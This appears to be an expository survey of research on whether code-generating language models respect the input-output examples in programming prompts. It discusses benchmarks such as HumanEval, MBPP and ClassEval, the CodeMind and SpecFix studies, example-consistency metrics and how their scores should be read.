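# Whether Code-Generating Language Models Follow the Input-Output Examples They Are Given

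## What it means for a program to respect an example

Code-generating language models turn a written request into a program. The request contains a description in ordinary language and often a few examples, each giving an input and the output the program should produce for it. Together, the description and examples make up the specification, which is everything the request requires of the program. Models sometimes write a program that fits the description but contradicts an example printed directly beneath it. Researchers have taken several approaches to studying how often this happens and why.

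The first task in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, has a typical prompt, and *ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023) labels its parts. The prompt opens with a function signature, the line that gives the function's name and the kinds of input and output it handles. This function takes a list of numbers and a threshold and returns true or false. A docstring, which is a block of explanatory text inside the function, comes next. One sentence describes the task, which is to check whether any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. Two examples follow. For [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] and a threshold of 0.5, the answer is False. For [1.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0] and a threshold of 0.3, the answer is True, since 2.8 and 3.0 are 0.2 apart.

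The model continues the prompt by writing the body of the function. In this basic set-up, the examples are just more text in the prompt. The model runs no code, so it finishes the program without testing it on them.

A computer can check whether a program respects an input-output example by running the program on the input and comparing the result with the expected output. Most other instructions to a language model require judgment, since reasonable people can disagree about whether a summary is concise or a piece of code is readable. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for running generated programs instead of comparing their text with a reference solution, because many differently written programs do the same thing. Among the programs their model produced, some incorrect ones shared more text with the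 reference solution than some correct ones did.

The check assumes that there is one right output. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) leaves out contest problems that accept several correct answers for this reason. An example can sometimes be written to allow for more than one correct output. One task in the MBPP+ benchmark, printed in full on EvalScope's *mbpp plus* page, converts both the program's output and the expected output to sets before comparing them, so the order of the elements doesn't matter.

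### Example consistency

Example consistency turns this check into a number. For a program P and a request that shows some examples, each with an input x and an expected output y,

EC(P) = (number of shown examples with P(x) = y) / (number of shown examples).

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure as part of SpecFix, a tool that rewrites ambiguous requests.

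The request "Remove duplicates from a list" might come with one example, in which [3, 1, 3, 2] should give [3, 1, 2]. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate an experiment on whether a model's program changes when only the expected outputs change. A program that goes through the list and keeps the first copy of each number returns [3, 1, 2], so its example consistency is 1. A program that sorts the distinct numbers returns [1, 2, 3] and scores 0, even though it satisfies the written request by removing the duplicates.

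A description is underspecified when more than one program satisfies it, as is the case here. Real programming languages resolve this ambiguity differently. The function on Wolfram's *DeleteDuplicates* page keeps the first copy of each element. The Lisp function on the University of Texas' *Remove-duplicates* page deletes from the front of the list and keeps the last copy, which would turn [3, 1, 3, 2] into [1, 3, 2]. Someone might also want only the numbers that never repeat, which gives [1, 2]. That makes four programs with four different outputs, and only one of them matches the example.

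Not every example is that informative. Suppose the request also shows [1, 2, 2] giving [1, 2]. The sorting program happens to get this one right, so its example consistency rises to 1/2. An example separates two programs only if their outputs on that input differ, so a request can contain many examples and still not show which of two readings is intended.

A model can also write different programs for the same request, so Jia and colleagues average over the programs they sample. If eight of ten programs keep first copies and two sort, the model's example consistency on the original one-example request is 0.8.

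### Four possible outcomes

A program can fit both the words and the examples, only the words, only the examples, or neither. All four kinds of program are easy to produce for the duplicates request, and running them on an input that isn't in the prompt helps to tell them apart.

| Outcome | Program | Output on the shown input [3, 1, 3, 2] | Output on an unseen input [5, 5, 2] | EC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
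| Words and example | Keep the first copy of each number | [3, 1, 2] | [5, 2] | 1 |
| Words only | Sort the distinct numbers | [1, 2, 3] | [2, 5] | 0 |
| Example only | Delete the third item | [3, 1, 2] | [5, 5] | 1 |
| Neither | Return the list unchanged | [3, 1, 3, 2] | [5, 5, 2] | 0 |

Deleting the third item is a poor way to remove duplicates, but a program that does this has the same example consistency as the correct one. A cruder program can get the same score by input matching, which means it checks whether the input is exactly [3, 1, 3, 2] and returns [3, 1, 2] if so, without any general rule.

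A program that fits only the examples can still look reasonable. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. They supplied three examples, such as removing "l" from "hello" to get "heo". No example had more than two copies of the character. Every program they sampled from their best model deleted all the copies, which fits the three examples but is wrong for strings with more than two. To see how common this was, they wrote harder tests for 50 tasks. The model had solved 33 of the tasks judging by the original examples, but only 29 of those solutions also passed the harder tests, so roughly 12% of the apparent solutions were wrong.

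Adding examples would help, but no finite number of them can determine a single program. If a program P reproduces every example in the request, then for any input the request does not show, another program Q could return something different on that input and match P everywhere else. Q would be just as consistent with the examples as P. Most functions accept an unlimited range of inputs, so there are unlimited such Qs. The description excludes most of them, and excluding the rest requires a sense of what a person would plausibly want.

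A correct program must therefore agree with the examples, but a program can agree with them and still be wrong. The examples are part of the specification, so a program that gets one wrong has failed, even if it fits a sensible reading of the description. This assumes that the example is right and compatible with the description, but benchmark authors sometimes make mistakes. The maintainers of EvalPlus, a project that adds tests to existing benchmarks, cut MBPP+ from 399 tasks to 378 after finding that some tasks had inherited wrong tests from the original MBPP.

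### Hidden tests and pass@1

Passing a few shown examples proves little about how a program handles other inputs, so benchmarks usually score programs with hidden tests, which are additional inputs and expected outputs that the model does not see. The main score is usually pass@1, the share of tasks on which a single generated program passes all the scoring tests. A program that passes 16 of 17 tests therefore gets the same score on that task as one that crashes immediately.

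Pass@1 belongs to a family of measures, pass@k, where k is the number of attempts and one success among them is enough. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n programs for a task, counting the c that pass, and computing

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all wrong. They then average over tasks. With k = 1 the formula shrinks to c/n, so 50 correct programs out of 200 give 0.25. Other experiments take one program per task and skip the estimate. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for instance, uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next piece of text and produces a single deterministic answer.

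Hidden tests are also finite, so a wrong program can pass them. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a function written by ChatGPT that should return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The function sorts them but then converts the result to a set, which does not preserve the order. It passed HumanEval's original tests but failed an added test in which both lists were [6, 8, 1]. Across 26 models, the larger test suite lowered pass@k by as much as 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on k.

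Even flawless hidden tests would not show whether a model used an example. A model that passes the duplicates task may have inferred from [3, 1, 2] that the original order matters, or keeping first copies may be its default reading, the interpretation it implements when it sees no examples. In the second case, deleting the example would have changed nothing. Models often pass without examples. When Liang and colleagues removed the examples from the prompts of HumanEval+, the extended version of HumanEval, Qwen3.8-27B still passed 89.6% of the tasks. A model can also pass from memory. *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026) reports that current models score above 90% on HumanEval and MBPP, and treats such scores as increasingly suspect because the models may have seen the tasks in training.

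Failures are no easier to interpret. The model may have disregarded the example, or it may have found the right rule but implemented it incorrectly. The request may also be incomplete. Liu and colleagues point out that a capable model can look incapable when a docstring omits which inputs to expect or how to handle errors. Austin and colleagues provide a rough measure of this effect from their clean-up of the wording and tests in MBPP. On 100 tasks compared before and after, the share that their largest model solved in at least one attempt rose from 63% to 79%. Some of the edits changed the tests, so clearer wording does not account for all of that gain.

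Scoring the same model with and without examples is a better test of whether it follows them, but the difference in scores is still ambiguous. An example can supply a missing constraint, but it can also just show the input format or nudge the model towards a different familiar solution. Liang and colleagues note that any of these can raise the pass rate.

### Where the benchmarks put their examples

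HumanEval consists of 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Its examples appear in the docstrings, in varying numbers and formats, and some tasks have none.

MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, has 974 short tasks that Austin and colleagues collected from crowdworkers. Three examples follow each description, written as assert statements, which raise an error unless the program's output equals the stated value. The original set-up scores programs with the same three assertions and no hidden tests, so passing a task means having an example consistency of 1. Later papers vary the prompt. *Dr. Boot* (2025) shows the model only the first assertion, and Du and colleagues list MBPP's input as the description alone. MBPP scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompt was used.

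HumanEval+ and MBPP+ keep the examples in the same places as HumanEval and MBPP but have 80 and 35 times as many tests, respectively, according to EvalPlus' *Benchmarks* page. HumanEval+ has about 764 tests per task. With MBPP+, the prompt can still include the three assertions while the added tests stay hidden, so it is much better than MBPP for checking whether a program follows a general rule.

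ClassEval, by Du and colleagues, has 100 tasks in which the model must write a whole class, a bundle of functions that share data. The model receives a skeleton of the class, with examples in the docstrings of the individual functions. In a vending-machine task, one example adds ten cans of Coke to a stock of ten, after which the inventory should show twenty. In *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that many of the docstrings were incomplete or inconsistent, and they published a repaired version of the benchmark, ClassEval-TDD.

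LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems and records their release dates so that researchers can test a model on problems newer than its training data. The problem statements include examples, often with an explanation, but scoring uses unseen tests, about 17 per problem in the 2024 release. The examples also serve as public tests, which a system can run on its program before submitting it.

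### Four readings of the evidence

Results from these benchmarks, and from experiments built for the purpose, point in different directions. They sort into four readings, which may hold for different models or different tasks:

- Models make use of examples, and their programs improve because the expected outputs contain information that the words lack.
- Models keep to their usual reading of the words, even when an example in the prompt contradicts it.
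- Models try to fit the examples but cannot work out the general rule that produces the outputs.
- Models follow the examples too closely, writing programs that reproduce the shown outputs and miss the general rule.

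## The view that models make use of examples

Some requests are nearly impossible to get right without an example. Given an ambiguous request about a list of numbers, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that returned the smallest number, so [2, 5, 4, 3] gave 2. The intended function used the smallest number as a position in the list and returned the number there. For this list it should return 4, which is at position 2, counting from zero. When researchers added the list and the expected output of 4 to the request, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that returned 4.

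Liu, Zhang and Jabbarvand (2024), in *CodeMind*, used this case to introduce specification reasoning, their name for using a test in the prompt to write a correct program. The model receives a description and one input i with its correct output o, then writes a program C, and succeeds if C(i) = o. With a single example in the prompt, success is the same as an example consistency of 1.

CodeMind is a framework for measuring how well language models reason about code. Its experiment on examples changed a lot between the 2024 version and a 2026 revision, and their numbers are not comparable.

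### A correct test, no test and a false test

The 2024 experiment covered 408 MBPP tasks and 162 HumanEval tasks. Eight models took part: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six smaller open models such as CodeLlama and StarCoder, all of them long since superseded. The researchers first removed the examples that HumanEval's prompts already contained. Each model then attempted every task under three conditions:

- The prompt contained the description and one correct test, picked at random from the benchmark's own tests.
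- The prompt contained only the description.
- The prompt contained the description and the same test with a false output. True became False, for instance, and a positive integer became a negative one far away from it.

In all three conditions, the researchers ran the finished program only on the original, correct test. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed it. The averages come from the researchers' published scores for each model.

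| Prompt | GPT-4, MBPP | GPT-4, HumanEval | Average of eight models, MBPP | Average of eight models, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description and correct test | 90.69 | 91.98 | 70.4 | 74.4 |
| Description only | 72.13 | 88.27 | 60.5 | 69.6 |
| Description and false test | 68.14 | 83.95 | 60.8 | 64.0 |

A correct test raised the pass rate by 7.36 points on average. Every model improved on MBPP, and all but WizardCoder, whose score stayed the same, improved on HumanEval. GPT-4 gained the most, more than 18 points on MBPP. It scored lower than GPT-3.5 on MBPP without a test (GPT-3.5 scored 78.87%) but higher with one (GPT-3.5 scored 85.05%). GPT-4 was the better of the two at programming, so many of its failures without a test probably came from missing information rather than a lack of skill.

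The 90.69% is GPT-4's average example consistency rather than an ordinary benchmark score, because in the correct-test condition the model could see the only test that counted. GPT-4 still failed the one example printed in its prompt on 38 of 408 MBPP tasks and 13 of 162 HumanEval tasks, or about 8 to 9% of the time. StarCoder failed it on 44% of the HumanEval tasks. The passes are also less impressive than they look, because a model could have passed by input matching alone.

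### What the false test adds

The correct-test and false-test prompts contain the same description and the same input, and differ only in the output. The false test lowered the pass rate by 10 points relative to the correct one. If models ignored the outputs, the two scores should have been about the same. The false test produced a lower score in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairings and a tie in the other. Liu and colleagues concluded that models can reason about test data and use it in the code they write, even when the data is deceptive.

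That inference seems right as far as it goes. Something about the printed output affected the programs.

The results are much less consistent when a false test is compared with no test. Adding a test with a wrong answer to the description lowered the average pass rate by only 2.65 points, and all of that drop came from HumanEval, where all eight models did worse. On MBPP, the average barely changed because four models did worse and four improved, including WizardCoder, which gained almost six points.

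A wrong expected output cannot help a model find the right program, so the rest of the test must have helped. An MBPP test shows how to call the function and the types of its inputs and output. HumanEval's prompts already give most of this in the function signature, which may be why a false test did not help there. On MBPP, the benefit of seeing the format and the harm from the wrong output seem to have roughly cancelled out.

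The false-test scores are meant to support this view, but they also show that the models mostly followed the description rather than the example. The false output always differs from the true one, so any program that passes the original test contradicts the example in its prompt. GPT-4 therefore contradicted the example on at least 68% of MBPP tasks and 84% of HumanEval tasks. This is often sensible. If a function is supposed to count something and the example has it returning a large negative number, the example is probably a mistake.

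The scores also don't distinguish programs that returned the false output, as the prompt specified, from programs that crashed, since both fail the original test. GPT-4 failed that test on 31.9% of MBPP tasks with the false output in the prompt and on 27.9% with no test in the prompt. The small difference suggests that GPT-4 did not often follow the false example.

### Thirteen models and full test suites

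The 2026 revision of CodeMind dropped MBPP and the false tests, added ClassEval, and increased the number of models to 13, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model wrote each program once from the description alone and once with one randomly chosen test added. This time the researchers ran every program on all of the task's tests. A program that only matched the given test's input would now fail, so an improvement has to carry over to other inputs.

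The table shows pass@1, in percent, for eight of the models.

| Model | HumanEval, no test | HumanEval, one test | ClassEval, no test | ClassEval, one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.95 | 96.95 | 78.29 | 94.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.29 | 96.34 | 72.44 | 90.98 |
| o4-mini | 96.95 | 96.95 | 70.98 | 88.78 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.63 | 90.24 | 61.46 | 69.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.10 | 83.54 | 60.49 | 72.20 |
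| SemCoder-S | 76.83 | 75.00 | 41.71 | 47.07 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.34 | 49.39 | 34.39 | 42.68 |
| CodeLlama 13B (base) | 31.10 | 29.88 | 25.85 | 42.20 |

The researchers report an average gain of 0.94 points on HumanEval and 9.78 on ClassEval, though their scores for the individual models give a slightly higher ClassEval average of 10.2. They repeated the experiment with different tests in the prompt, and the average gains over the two runs were similar, at 1.44 points on HumanEval and 9.68 on ClassEval.

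All 13 models improved on ClassEval when given a test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 21.7% of the functions when given no test and 5.9% when given one, so a single example removed nearly three-quarters of its failures. This is probably the best single result supporting the view that models make use of examples. It comes from the strongest model in the group, and the programs had to pass tests that the model had not seen.

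On HumanEval, seven models improved, three stayed level and three got worse. The best models had almost no room to improve, but that can't fully explain the results. Without a test, the base version of CodeLlama 13B failed more than two-thirds of the HumanEval problems, and adding a test made it slightly worse. The same model gained more than 16 points on ClassEval.

The difference more likely lies in the descriptions, since an example helps more when the description leaves more out. The researchers examined ClassEval functions that models got wrong without a test and right with one, and they suspect that the benchmark's ambiguous wording explains the larger gain.

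### The student-grades program

One of the functions they examined belongs to a class that manages student records. According to its description, the function should return a list of the names of all students who have any score below 60. The surrounding code shows that the class stores students in a dictionary, which links each name to some data, but the dictionary starts out empty and nothing in the prompt describes the data.

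Without a test to show the data format, GPT-4 wrote a program for data in which each name leads directly to a set of scores, as in {'Bob': {'Physics': 50}}. In the benchmark, each name leads to a record with the student's name, grade and major, and the scores are one level further down under "courses". The program treated every entry in the record as a score and crashed when it compared a piece of text with the number 60.

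When the prompt included a test, GPT-4 had five complete records to work from. It wrote a program that looked up "courses" first, and this version passed all five of the benchmark's tests. GPT-4 also worked through the example in its written reasoning. Alice has 90 and 80, Bob has 50, Charlie has 70, David has exactly 60, which is not below 60, and Eve has 90. The answer should be ['Bob'], which matches the test's expected output.

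GPT-4 clearly used the example, but it is less clear that it used the expected output. The missing information was the layout of the records, which was in the input. Once the layout is known, the description alone implies that the answer is ['Bob'], so GPT-4 had everything it needed to fix the program without the expected output.

In the request about the smallest number, by contrast, the list [2, 5, 4, 3] doesn't show that the smallest number is a position, so only the expected output of 4 could have ruled out GPT-3.5's first reading. The same is true of the duplicates request from the previous section, because the list [3, 1, 3, 2] is compatible with any order of results.

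### Format or outputs

The main objection to this view is that a gain may come from the format alone, which Liang and colleagues also raise against pass rates in general. The objection applies to the 2026 CodeMind results because they compare a whole test with no test. If most of the ClassEval gain came from cases like the student records, the gain reflects how badly the benchmark documents its data, and a model could have achieved much of it without using the expected outputs.

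The false-test experiment answers part of the objection, because the input stayed the same and changing the output still made a difference of 10 points. But a false output can do harm even if a correct output does no good. A model might write the right program from the description and the input format, and fail only when it is given an output that makes no sense. Finding out whether correct outputs help requires a comparison with inputs alone. Liang and colleagues made this comparison, and adding correct outputs raised accuracy on MBPP+ for all five of their models.

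So the outputs contribute something, at least on short tasks. Nobody has made the same comparison for the CodeMind experiment on ClassEval, so the share of Claude's 16 points that came from the outputs is unknown.

### The specification reasoning score

The 2026 revision also combines the results with and without a test into one score for each model and benchmark. The score is p multiplied by e^x, where p is the model's pass@1 without the test and x grows with the number of recovered tasks, which are those the model fails without the test and solves with it. The score is meant to separate models that are about equally good without a test. For example, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro solve 61.46% and 60.49% of ClassEval from descriptions alone, but Gemini recovers more tasks and gets a score of 70.99%, against 66.13% for GPT-4.

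The printed formula has x as a sum over tasks, which cannot be what the researchers computed. GPT-4's HumanEval results fit six recovered tasks, and 0.8963 × e^6 is about 362, in a score that is meant to be a percentage. Dividing the sum by the 164 tasks in HumanEval gives

0.8963 × e^(6/164) = 0.9297,

which is the published score. The same calculation, with a suitable whole number of recovered tasks, reproduces eight of the 13 HumanEval scores to two decimal places. Taking an average also keeps the score from exceeding 1. The recovered share can be at most 1 − p, and p × e^(1 − p) is never greater than 1.

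Some ClassEval scores do not fit even the corrected formula. GPT-4's score implies that it recovered 7.3% of the functions, but its pass rate rose by 8.3 points, and a pass rate cannot rise by more than the share of functions recovered. StarCoder2's score has the same problem.

A bigger weakness is that the formula has no term for tasks that a model solves without the test but fails with it. The base version of CodeLlama 13B solved fewer HumanEval tasks with a test than without, yet its score of 32.29% is higher than either pass rate. The formula also gives zero to a model that makes the best possible use of examples, solving no tasks without a test and every task when given one.

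The gains need to be interpreted alongside the losses. GPT-4 solved 147 HumanEval tasks without a test and 148 with one, so if it recovered six, it must have lost five. Almost any change to a prompt will change the results on a few borderline tasks in either direction, and six gains against five losses look like that kind of variation. Claude's ClassEval results look very different. Its percentages correspond to 321 and 386 functions out of 410, and its score is consistent with 69 recovered functions, which leaves only four losses. Counts of gains and losses would have been more informative than the score.

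The revised score also no longer matches the definition of specification reasoning, which concerns whether a program returns the right output for the shown input. The 2024 experiment measured exactly that, but the revised score depends on the whole test suite. A program that reproduces the shown example but fails on an unrelated input counts as a failure, so the revised score can't show how often the newer models contradict an example in the prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ClassEval, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 5.9%.

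### Predicting an output and using a test

GPT-4's reasoning about the student records suggests that one way a model might use a test is to work through the input step by step and check that its program would produce the expected output. CodeMind measures this tracing ability separately. The model receives a finished program and an input, and has to predict the output without running the program.

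If models used tests by tracing them, those that are better at tracing should also benefit more from a test. SemCoder-S is a good case for checking this because it is the base version of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, trained further on explanations of how programs turn inputs into outputs. This training raised the share of correct predictions on ClassEval from 50% to 61%. But with a test in the prompt, SemCoder-S wrote correct code for 47.07% of ClassEval's functions, hardly more than the base model's 46.59%. On HumanEval, SemCoder-S did slightly worse with a test than without one.

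The two percentages for SemCoder-S also imply that on at least an eighth of the ClassEval functions, it could predict the output of a correct program but could not write one when given a test. The researchers found many such mismatches when they compared predicting output, writing code with a test, and simplifying a deliberately convoluted program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded at all three tasks on 80.14% of the HumanEval and ClassEval programs. The 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder did so on 23.23%, and CodeLlama 34B on 15.25%. The researchers concluded that being able to follow a program's execution does not necessarily make a model better at using a test.

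A less damning explanation for some of these mismatches is that a model may understand what a test requires but be unable to write a program that passes it. In the prediction task, the model is given the finished program, which it has to produce itself in the writing task. Specification reasoning scores fall steeply for functions that depend on other functions in the same class, with correlations between −0.73 and −0.93 depending on the model, and one more example does little to help with that difficulty.

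The opposite mismatch, in which a model writes a correct program but mispredicts its output, is harder to reconcile with the idea that models trace their tests. In the 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues asked models what their own correct programs would return for a test input. GPT-4 was right for 82.62% of its correct MBPP programs and CodeLlama for only 43.53%. CodeLlama can't have been checking its programs by tracing them very often, or at least not successfully.

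The 2026 revision describes a bug-repair experiment in which the prompt contained a faulty program, its description and a test. One program was supposed to multiply the odd digits of a number. For 5576543 these are 5, 5, 7, 5 and 3, and the test gave their product, 2625. Gemini 1.5 Pro left out one of the 5s when it worked through the example, which would make the product 525. It also misidentified the bug's location, but still wrote a correct repair. The researchers read 348 successful repairs by models that had failed at least one of the reasoning tasks on the same program, and judged that 141 came from shortcuts in the wording or from lucky mistakes. In those cases, the models were given the test and wrote correct programs, but did not correctly reason from the test to the repair.

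## The view that models keep to their usual reading of the words

A model may implement the familiar reading of a request even when a correct example in the prompt rules that reading out. The clearest cases come from the work that introduced example consistency and SpecFix, a tool for rewriting ambiguous requests. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that work, describes three requests that DeepSeek-V3 usually or always got wrong, although each came with a correct example.

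### Connections, vowels and a pyramid

The first request concerns a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by connections. The program receives the connections as a list of pairs. The program should "remove all connections that repeat between the same nodes" and keep the others in order. In the example, [(1, 2), (2, 3), (2, 1)] should give [(2, 3)].

The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) join the same two nodes, so that connection repeats. Removing it could mean either of two things:

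- Keep the first copy and delete the later ones, which gives [(1, 2), (2, 3)].
- Delete every copy of a connection that repeats, which gives [(2, 3)].

The duplicates request from the first section allows the same choice between readings. For the graph, the example makes clear that the second reading is right.

Jia and colleagues sampled 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3. All 20 kept the first copy and returned [(1, 2), (2, 3)], so the example consistency was 0. People usually want to keep one copy when they remove duplicates, and the standard way to do this in Python is to record the items seen so far and skip any that come up again. The program printed in the paper uses this method. It also treats (1, 2) and (2, 1) as the same connection, which the wording only suggests, so the example may have had some influence.

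The second request is a HumanEval task. The program should encode a message by swapping the case of all letters and replacing each vowel with the letter two places later in the alphabet. One of its two examples turns "test" into "TGST", which is the result of taking the steps in order, with "TEST" in between. Only two of the 20 programs did this. The other 18 replaced the vowels but swapped the case of only the consonants, which gives "TgST", so example consistency was 0.1. Jia and colleagues blame the missing "and" or "then" between the two instructions. That seems generous to the model, since the request says to swap the case of *all* letters, and the 18 programs arguably broke the description as well as the example.

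The third request, from MBPP, asks for the surface area of a square pyramid with a given base edge and height. For a base edge of 3 and a height of 4, the answer should be 33. "Height" normally means the vertical distance from the base to the tip, and all 20 programs used it that way. They first worked out the slant height, the distance up the middle of a sloping face:

√(1.5² + 4²) ≈ 4.27, so the area is 3² + 2 × 3 × 4.27 ≈ 34.63.

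If 4 is already the slant height, the area is 3² + 2 × 3 × 4 = 33, which matches the example.

This example is much harder to use than the one for the graph. Anyone can see that (1, 2) is missing from [(2, 3)], but readers have to try both formulas to learn from 33 which height is meant. Even with µFix, a method that makes the model analyse its examples step by step, the model got 34.632 and attributed the difference from 33 to rounding. Most people would probably also have assumed vertical height.

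Calling any of these the model's default reading is an inference, because Jia and colleagues did not run the requests without their examples. The inference is fairly safe for the connections and the pyramid, where twenty programs all implemented the most ordinary sense of the words. One would expect that result if the example had played no part in the choice.

### How SpecFix rewrites a description

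SpecFix first samples 20 programs for the request from the model. The model also writes test inputs. SpecFix runs every program on these inputs and groups the programs that return the same outputs. Each group represents one interpretation of the request.

SpecFix then calculates two numbers. One is example consistency, averaged over the 20 programs. The other is semantic entropy, which measures how much the programs differ in behaviour:

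SE = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the programs in group i. The encoding request, with groups of 10% and 90%, has an entropy of about 0.47. An even split between two groups would give 1, and a single group gives 0.

The connections request has an entropy of 0 even though every program is wrong, because entropy measures only disagreement among the programs. ClarifyGPT, an older tool, treats a request as ambiguous when its entropy is above zero, so it would have produced no clarifying questions here. The mistake can be found only by checking the programs against the example.

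If entropy is 0 and example consistency is 1, SpecFix leaves the description unchanged. Otherwise it needs a program that fits the examples. For the encoding request, it can select the group of two programs that passed both examples, even though the other group is nine times as large. For the connections and pyramid requests, no sampled program fits the examples, so SpecFix takes a program from the largest group and prompts the model to correct it, using the actual and expected outputs. The correction to the pyramid program deleted the line that calculated the slant height.

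The last step is to revise the description to match the chosen program. The model receives the description and the chosen and rejected programs with their outputs, and has to find the wording that allowed the rejected behaviour and concisely revise it. For the graph, the model added an instruction to keep only connections that appear exactly once. For the pyramid, it specified that the height was the slant height. For the encoding task, it split the instruction into two sentences and began the second with "Additionally".

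SpecFix samples 20 more programs from the new description and keeps the rewrite if example consistency has gone up and entropy has gone down. It presumably also accepts unchanged entropy, because otherwise it would discard the rewrites for the connections and the pyramid, where entropy was already at its minimum of 0.

With the new descriptions, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a correct program every time for all three requests. It had previously succeeded 0%, 10% and 0% of the time.

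### Results on whole benchmarks

In a preprint, Jia and colleagues tested SpecFix with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. SpecFix changed 23.93% of the descriptions, and pass@1 on those rose by 33.66% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. They also report an absolute increase of 4.3% over the whole benchmarks, but the published scores match that number only as a relative gain. The average gain was about 3.6 percentage points.

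The conference version added GPT-4o-mini and LiveCodeBench. In this version, SpecFix changed 43.58% of the descriptions, largely because it changed between two-thirds and four-fifths of those in LiveCodeBench. Pass@1 on the changed descriptions rose by about 11 points, a relative gain of 30.9%. Jia and colleagues report an overall gain of 4.09 points, while a plain average of their scores gives 3.7.

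Some of this improvement comes from making the programs agree with each other rather than with the examples. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran SpecFix with one target at a time. The table shows pass@1 in percent, with averages calculated from the individual models' scores.

| Benchmark and models | Original description | Entropy only | Example consistency only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
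| HumanEval+, GPT-4o | 82.0 | 84.1 | 86.6 | 87.6 |
| HumanEval+, average of four | 84.0 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| MBPP+, average of four | 78.1 | 78.3 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, average of four | 32.0 | 33.9 | 34.7 | 35.5 |

For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, SpecFix gained 4.6 points by targeting example consistency alone and 2.1 by targeting entropy alone. Example consistency was the more useful target in all 12 pairings of model and benchmark. On MBPP+, reducing entropy had almost no effect. In the pyramid task, which comes from MBPP, every program made the same mistake. If many of the benchmark's other failures are similar, SpecFix has no disagreement between programs to reduce in those cases.

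### The same content in words

The successful rewrites are the main argument for this view. The same model wrote the failing programs, the rewritten requests, and the correct programs that followed, so a lack of programming skill can't explain the failures. The original request already contained the necessary information in an example, but the model used it only after a sentence stated the same thing.

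The comparison methods suggest that clearer wording alone is not enough to help. In one of them, called Vanilla Repair, the model looks for ambiguities in a description and resolves them with the most likely interpretation, without running any programs. GPT-4o rewrote 62.8% of the HumanEval+ descriptions this way, and its pass@1 fell from 82.0% to 80.1%. This is roughly what one would expect if the most likely interpretation is itself the mistake, because the rewrite then puts that mistake into the description.

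An adapted version of ClarifyGPT had the model ask clarifying questions and answer them from the examples. For the encoding request, the model asked five questions, four of them irrelevant, and answered the fifth inconclusively. The success rate dropped from 10% to 0, so telling the model to consult the examples was evidently not enough.

It is harder to tell whether the model preferred its usual reading or failed to work out the right one. SpecFix helps the model by running the programs and reporting which outputs are wrong. In the encoding task, DeepSeek-V3 had already produced the right program twice. It also found the slant-height formula after being told that its answer was 34.63 instead of 33. In both cases the model could find the rule but mostly didn't do so from the prompt alone. That favours the usual-reading view, though only weakly for the pyramid, since being told that a program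 is wrong is a large hint.

The benchmark gains also come from several kinds of repair. The preprint's appendix sorts the successful repairs that the researchers inspected into three types, and only one involves a phrase with two meanings. For example, one HumanEval task is to check whether two words "have the same characters", and its examples show that "abcd" and "dddddddabc" do. The rewrite specifies that frequency and order don't matter. Other repairs spelled out an edge case, such as what to return when a range's lower limit is above its upper limit, or a detail of format, such as leaving out quotation marks. A model that misses an edge case hasn't necessarily followed a different reading of the words. Across the preprint's experiments, only about a third of the rewrites raised pass@1, and most of the others made no difference.

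Models seem to share some of their usual readings. Descriptions rewritten for one model raised the pass@1 of the others by an average of 10.48% in relative terms. The worst exception was GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of MBPP+, which lowered the scores of all three other models by three to six points.

### Names, keywords and examples

In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation*, Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023) altered the prompts in HumanEval and MBPP. They replaced the function's name with "func", deleted keywords from the description, or deleted the examples. An automatic filter let them delete a keyword only if something similar remained elsewhere in the prompt, so in principle a careful reader could still recover the task.

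The models were Codex, CodeGen, InCoder, Bloom and CodeParrot, all from the early years of code generation. The meaningless name lowered their scores by 19% on average. Deleting one keyword lowered them by 15%, deleting all of the keywords by 22%, and deleting the examples by 15%. Removing both the name and the keywords reduced scores the most, by about 40%, even though the examples were still there. Codex's pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 49.4% to 24.2% with this change, compared with a fall to 41.4% when only the examples were removed.

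Mouselinos and colleagues concluded that the models relied mainly on the description. They also suspected that a familiar function name prompts a model to reproduce code that appeared under similar names in its training data. If so, this is one source of a usual reading, and it explains why the name mattered even when the description was intact.

One of their failures directly contradicts an example. The task is to swap the case of the letters in a string, or to reverse the string if it contains no letters. After the filter removed the words "reverse its" from the instruction about case, a small version of InCoder wrote a program that reversed any string containing a non-letter. One example turns "#a@C" into "#A@c", but this program returns "C@a#". The removal also made the sentence hard to read, which shows that the filter could remove more than a redundant hint.

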